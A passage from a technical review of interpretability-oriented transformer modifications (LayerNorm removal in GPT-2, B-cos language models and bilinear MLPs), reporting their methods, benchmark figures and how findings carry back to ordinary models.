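The model without LayerNorm is overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper gives the first calibration figure as 0.0019, but its confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020 suggests a misprint.) The disabled neurons are only part of the cause. In the GPT-2 Small control, disabling the top three neurons produced the same entropy as removing LayerNorm, but the losses still differed by about 0.06.

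Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, describe another possible cause. With a final normalization, the network can't reduce its loss by making the last residual vector longer, because the division cancels the change. Without it, scaling up the scores lowers the loss whenever the correct token has the highest score. For example, if the correct token scores 2 and the only other token scores 0, the loss is 0.127, and doubling the scores lowers it to 0.018. Training therefore pushes the scores up, and the scores of their small transformers grew quickly when they removed the final normalization without replacing it. Baroni and colleagues' penalty can't fully prevent this, because its target is the average of the current batch, which can also grow.

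Kanavalau and colleagues fade out normalization in all chosen layers at once. They mix the normalized vector with a fixed rescaling and reduce the normalized share to zero. In transformers with up to 30 million parameters trained on simple stories, this raised the loss by 0.7 to 1.5 percent when they kept the final normalization. The final normalization prevents the growth in scores, but it keeps direct logit attribution inexact.

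They also fine-tuned GPT-2 XL in this way. Its loss on the unfiltered Pile was 2.53 with the final normalization and 2.65 without it, so the runaway values can be avoided. They have not tested their method on larger models, where they expect unusually large activations to be a concern.

### The first token without LayerNorm

In ordinary GPT-2 models, the residual vector of the first token is several times longer than the others. In GPT-2 Medium, its length jumps from about 500 to 3,600 at the third layer. After LayerNorm is removed, the length stays between about 300 and 500, even in runs without the additional penalty. A long vector does little harm when LayerNorm rescales it before each layer, but with constant denominators it would overwhelm any component that takes it as input.

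The share of heads that give the first token at least 30 percent of their attention fell only from 55 to 45 percent, so the great length of its vector can't be the whole reason that heads attend to it. Golden found that the first token's matrix has the largest singular values in several other models. Computing frozen-gate maps for the GPT-2 models with and without LayerNorm would test whether these singular values depend on the vector's length.

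### B-cos networks

Removing LayerNorm makes one kind of gate constant. B-cos networks instead keep the gates and add a new kind, chosen to make the matrix for each input easier to interpret. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced these networks for images in 2022, and Wang, Rao and colleagues adapted them to language models in *B-cos LM* (2025).

Wang and colleagues write the output of a network as

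$$f(x) = W(x)\,x + b(x),$$

where the matrix $W(x)$ and the net bias $b(x)$ both depend on the input. As in the denoisers, deleting every additive constant removes $b(x)$. The second change replaces each dot product $w \cdot x$ in a linear layer with

$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = (\hat w \cdot x)\,|\cos(x, \hat w)|^{B-1},$$

where $\hat w$ is $w$ rescaled to length one and $B$ is a number that the designer chooses. The power of the cosine is a gate. At $B = 1$ it disappears.

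For an input of length 10, a weight vector with a cosine of 0.9 to the input gives 9 at $B = 1$ and 8.1 at $B = 2$. With a cosine of 0.1, the output falls from 1 to 0.1. The gate thus shrinks the output of poorly aligned weights, and the network can't compensate by making them longer, because $\hat w$ always has length one. It can only produce a large output by turning the weights toward patterns that occur in the input. The training loss (binary cross-entropy) falls as the score for the correct class rises, which further encourages this alignment. The rows of $W(x)$ should therefore come to resemble the relevant parts of the input.

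Wang and colleagues converted BERT and two related models and trained them with $B = 1.5$ to classify news topics (AG News), film reviews (IMDB) and hate speech (HateXplain). A token's contribution is its part of $W(x)\,x$ for the predicted class. In a deletion test, they masked 10 to 90 percent of the tokens, highest-ranked first, and averaged the fall in the probability of the predicted class. The table gives the scores for BERT (higher is better).

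| Dataset | Best of six other methods, ordinary BERT | Gradient times input, B-cos BERT | $W(x)\,x$, B-cos BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 52.2 | 26.9 | 64.2 |
| IMDB | 58.3 | 61.7 | 75.3 |
| HateXplain | 44.9 | 44.9 | 59.7 |

The first and last columns come from different models, so the B-cos model may score higher partly because it depends on fewer words. Comparing the last two columns is fairer because both use the same model. On B-cos BERT, the strongest competing method on the first two datasets fits a simple model to the effects of deleting random words. It scored 58.0 and 70.1, below $W(x)\,x$.

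Another test joins passages from different classes and measures how much of the positive credit for each class falls on the passage from that class. B-cos did best on two datasets, but on IMDB it scored 70.3, slightly below the 71.3 for another method on ordinary BERT. Five human raters also found the B-cos explanations easier to understand and agreed with them more.

Accuracy fell by about one percentage point on AG News and HateXplain. On IMDB it fell from 94.1 to 89.9 percent, and 20 additional rounds of pretraining raised it to 91.8. A larger $B$ also made the model rely more on misleading patterns in the training data. In the HateXplain test set, 49 percent of the examples containing the word "black" are labeled positive. Ordinary BERT labeled 53 percent of them positive, and B-cos BERT labeled 57 percent positive at $B = 1.5$ and 74 percent at $B = 2.5$. All the experiments used classifiers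 that read a whole text at once, so they do not show whether the method works for models that generate text.

### Whether alignment settles the choice of matrix

Many matrices reproduce a given output exactly, and even a single B-cos unit has at least two natural ones. For $\hat w = (1, 0)$, $x = (3, 4)$ and $B = 2$, the cosine between $\hat w$ and $x$ is 0.6, so the output is $3 \times 0.6 = 1.8$.

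| Method | Coefficients | Contribution of the 3 | Contribution of the 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine frozen | (0.6, 0) | 1.8 | 0 |
| Ordinary Jacobian | (0.984, −0.288) | 2.95 | −1.15 |

Both rows add up to 1.8. The ordinary Jacobian is exact because scaling the input leaves the cosine unchanged, so the unit is homogeneous of degree one. In this case the Jacobian is also more informative about the second entry. Setting the 4 to zero raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3, so the 4 was lowering the output, which the row with the frozen cosine does not show.

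Alignment reduces the disagreement between the two methods. If $x$ points exactly along $\hat w$, the cosine is 1 and both methods give the coefficients $\hat w$. The rank-one matrix built from only the input and the output gives the same coefficients, because $\hat w$ is then the input rescaled to length one. The choice of matrix therefore no longer matters, but the row is now only a rescaled copy of the input.

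Real units are far from this limit, and a B-cos language model still contains attention and normalization, where one must choose what to freeze. The choice matters because the ordinary gradient times the input did worse than the frozen description on all three datasets. B-cos training makes one exact description more useful, but the other matrices are exact too, so the reason to prefer it is that it does better in deletion tests.

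### Bilinear MLPs

A bilinear MLP is a SwiGLU layer without its activation function. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, analyzed such layers, which compute

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_2\,\big(Wx \odot Vx\big).$$

The layer is still nonlinear because it multiplies two functions of the input. But no term in its output is more complicated than a product of two input entries, so a fixed table of numbers describes the layer for every input.

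To see this, choose a direction $u$ in the output, such as the one that raises the score of a particular word. Let $w_k$ and $v_k$ be the $k$-th rows of $W$ and $V$, written as column vectors, and let $c_k$ be the effect of hidden unit $k$ on the output along $u$. Then

$$u \cdot \text{MLP}(x) = \sum_k c_k\,(w_k \cdot x)(v_k \cdot x) = x^T Q\,x, \qquad Q = \tfrac12 \sum_k c_k\,\big(w_k v_k^T + v_k w_k^T\big).$$

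$Q$ is symmetric, so it has perpendicular eigenvectors $e_i$ of length one with real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and

$$u \cdot \text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(e_i \cdot x)^2 .$$

For a single unit that computes $ab$, the eigenvalues are $\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$, and the formula becomes $\tfrac14(a+b)^2 - \tfrac14(a-b)^2$. Building a frozen-gate map requires choosing how to divide the credit for this product between $a$ and $b$. $Q$ does not depend on that choice, and it gives the correct output at every input. For example, it gives 2 at $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, and −2 when $a$ changes to −1.

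Pearce and colleagues first trained small networks with one bilinear layer to recognize handwritten digits. Only a few of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were large, and their eigenvectors looked like pieces of the digit, such as the top stroke of a 5. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors lowered accuracy by about 0.01 percent. The leading eigenvectors were similar across training runs, with cosines of 0.8 to 0.9. In networks trained without added noise, some eigenvectors were concentrated on pixels near the edge of the image, a sign of overfitting. The team used that pattern to construct by hand a mask that caused misclassifications.

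Pearce and colleagues tested the method on a challenge with a known answer, in which a network had to decide whether an image resembled either a particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. The method doesn't work on the challenge's original network, so they trained a bilinear one on the same task. The analysis found one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector showed the target picture.

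In language models, the analysis needs a set of meaningful output directions, which Pearce and colleagues took from sparse autoencoders. In a model with 33 million parameters trained on children's stories, they found a feature that promotes words such as "good" after a negation. Features for "not" and features for negative words interact strongly with each other but hardly at all with themselves, so the output feature needs both. Two eigenvectors predicted the output feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66. Pearce and colleagues describe this example as cherry-picked.

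They also tested many features in models with up to 335 million parameters. Most had a correlation above 0.75 when approximated with two eigenvectors, but the result depends heavily on the autoencoder. Training an autoencoder 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59 and hardly changed its reconstruction error.

Bilinear layers perform only slightly worse than SwiGLU. In a six-layer model, the loss was 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU after training on the same amount of data, and the losses were practically equal after the same training time. Pearce and colleagues also converted TinyLlama, an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters, by gradually lowering Swish's parameter $\beta$ from 1 to 0, where the gate becomes linear. This raised the loss by about 0.05 compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

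### Carrying findings back to ordinary models

| | LayerNorm removal | B-cos models | Bilinear MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the model | Constant denominators | No biases, and a cosine gate in every linear layer | No activation function in the MLP's gate |
| What becomes exact | A component's direct effect on the scores, for all inputs | The sum of token contributions, for one input at a time | A whole MLP layer, for all inputs |
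| What stays nonlinear | Attention and MLPs | Attention, normalization, activation functions and the cosine gates | Attention, normalization and the products in the MLPs |
| Largest language model tested | 1.5 billion parameters | BERT-sized classifiers | 335 million parameters analyzed, 1.1 billion converted |

The GPT-2 models without LayerNorm stay closest to their originals. Baroni and colleagues offer them as stand-ins for the ordinary models but advise caution, because the internals are similar but not identical. For example, confidence neurons have no effect on the altered model's predictions, so a researcher who studied only that model would miss their role in the original. A finding about attention or an earlier MLP may well apply to the original GPT-2, but a researcher would have to repeat the decisive intervention there to confirm it.

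B-cos explanations are harder to apply to the original model because B-cos training changes which words the model uses. They describe the converted classifier, whose decisions on hate speech differ from ordinary BERT's, so they are most useful to someone who intends to deploy the B-cos model itself.

Of the three approaches, bilinear layers allow the most complete analysis, but only of one layer at a time. Two stacked layers already produce products of four input entries, with normalization and attention in between. The converted TinyLlama could connect this analysis to ordinary models, because it started as a SwiGLU model trained on 3 trillion tokens, but Pearce and colleagues report only its loss. The next step would be to find a circuit in its eigenvectors and test whether the same intervention has the same effect in the original TinyLlama.
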